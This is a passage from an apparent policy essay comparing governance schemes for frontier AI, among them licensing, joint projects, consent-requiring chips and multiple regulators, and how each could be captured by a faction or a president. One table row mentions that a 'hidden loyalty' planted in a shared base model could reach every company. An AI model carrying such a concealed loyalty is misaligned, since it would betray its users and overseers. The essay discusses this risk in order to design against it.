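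| Licensed developers, with approval for larger training runs | The agency's head, the president who appoints that person, or large companies that shape the tests | Large for American closed models; none for foreign open ones | Slows every developer, if the agency treats them alike |
| One project for base models, adapted by many companies | The project's managers or the president; a hidden loyalty could reach every company | Fewer places to steal base models, but many companies that could misuse them | Ends the American race in pre-training, but not the race with China |
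| International project with shared votes | The government with the most votes, or the company that does the training | One heavily guarded set of weights, though a very attractive target | Ends racing among members and may worsen it with countries outside |
| Hardware that needs several parties' consent | Whoever approves the updates or makes the sealed chips | Keeps models on approved chips with their safeguards; does nothing about older chips | Lets rivals verify limits without seeing each other's secrets |
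| Government purchase from several suppliers | The president or the buying agency | Small, apart from security terms in the contracts | Probably makes it worse, since a slow supplier may lose the contract |

Licensing and consent requirements built into chips do the most to limit misuse and racing while still allowing several developers, but they also give the most power to whoever approves the training runs.

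### When the rule-maker is the target

A faction that captured a licensing agency could approve a loyal developer's training runs and delay everyone else's until the loyal one was far ahead. This would undo much of the protection that comes from having rival developers, even though capturing the agency wouldn't itself give the faction a frontier model to use against people.

The government already has a mild version of this power. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary review of the strongest closed models, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using tests that officials may classify. A person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined the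 key terms. The company's staff would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. Leading models have typically held the top score for about seven weeks, so a 30-day delay could use up more than half of a developer's lead. The developer could refuse the review, but it might be afraid to after what happened to Anthropic.

Large companies could also shape the rules in their favour. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. Adam Thierer called it a "de facto licensing regime". According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

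Publishing the rules is the simplest safeguard. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the policy non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. A developer that could read the rules and see past decisions could show a court that the government had treated it unfairly. Officials would have to keep some test questions secret, particularly about biological weapons, but they could still publish the thresholds, the deadlines and the reasons for each decision.

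Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight from the national security agencies to a civilian one. That would probably make the oversight easier for Congress and reporters to follow. It wouldn't do much to constrain a president, since one has already dismissed members of the FTC, which is civilian and supposedly independent.

Congress could also limit the rule-maker's power. For example, a law could let an agency reject a training run only on listed safety grounds, and approve the run automatically if the agency misses its deadline. Officials could then no longer punish a developer by ignoring its application. But an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through by default, so the riskiest training runs would need an exception, which officials would have an incentive to stretch.

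Polycentric governance also suggests having more than one rule-maker. The United States already has several, since states have passed their own AI safety laws. Crowell & Moring mentions transparency plans and incident reports in several states, safety audits in Illinois and a new process for validating AI auditors in California. A president who captured the federal regulator wouldn't control California's. The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, which would remove this protection along with the extra paperwork.

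If any of five developers can release a model, the least cautious one decides whether it comes out. Letting any of three regulators block a release gives that decision to the most cautious regulator, which is better when a mistake would be permanent. But a faction that captured one regulator could then hold up a rival's model indefinitely. To prevent this, Congress could make a single regulator's objection lapse after 60 days unless a second regulator or a court supported it. A faction would then need to control two of the three regulators to block a rival for longer, or to release a dangerous model over the third's objection. To keep a president from controlling two, at least two would have to answer to someone else, such as state governments.
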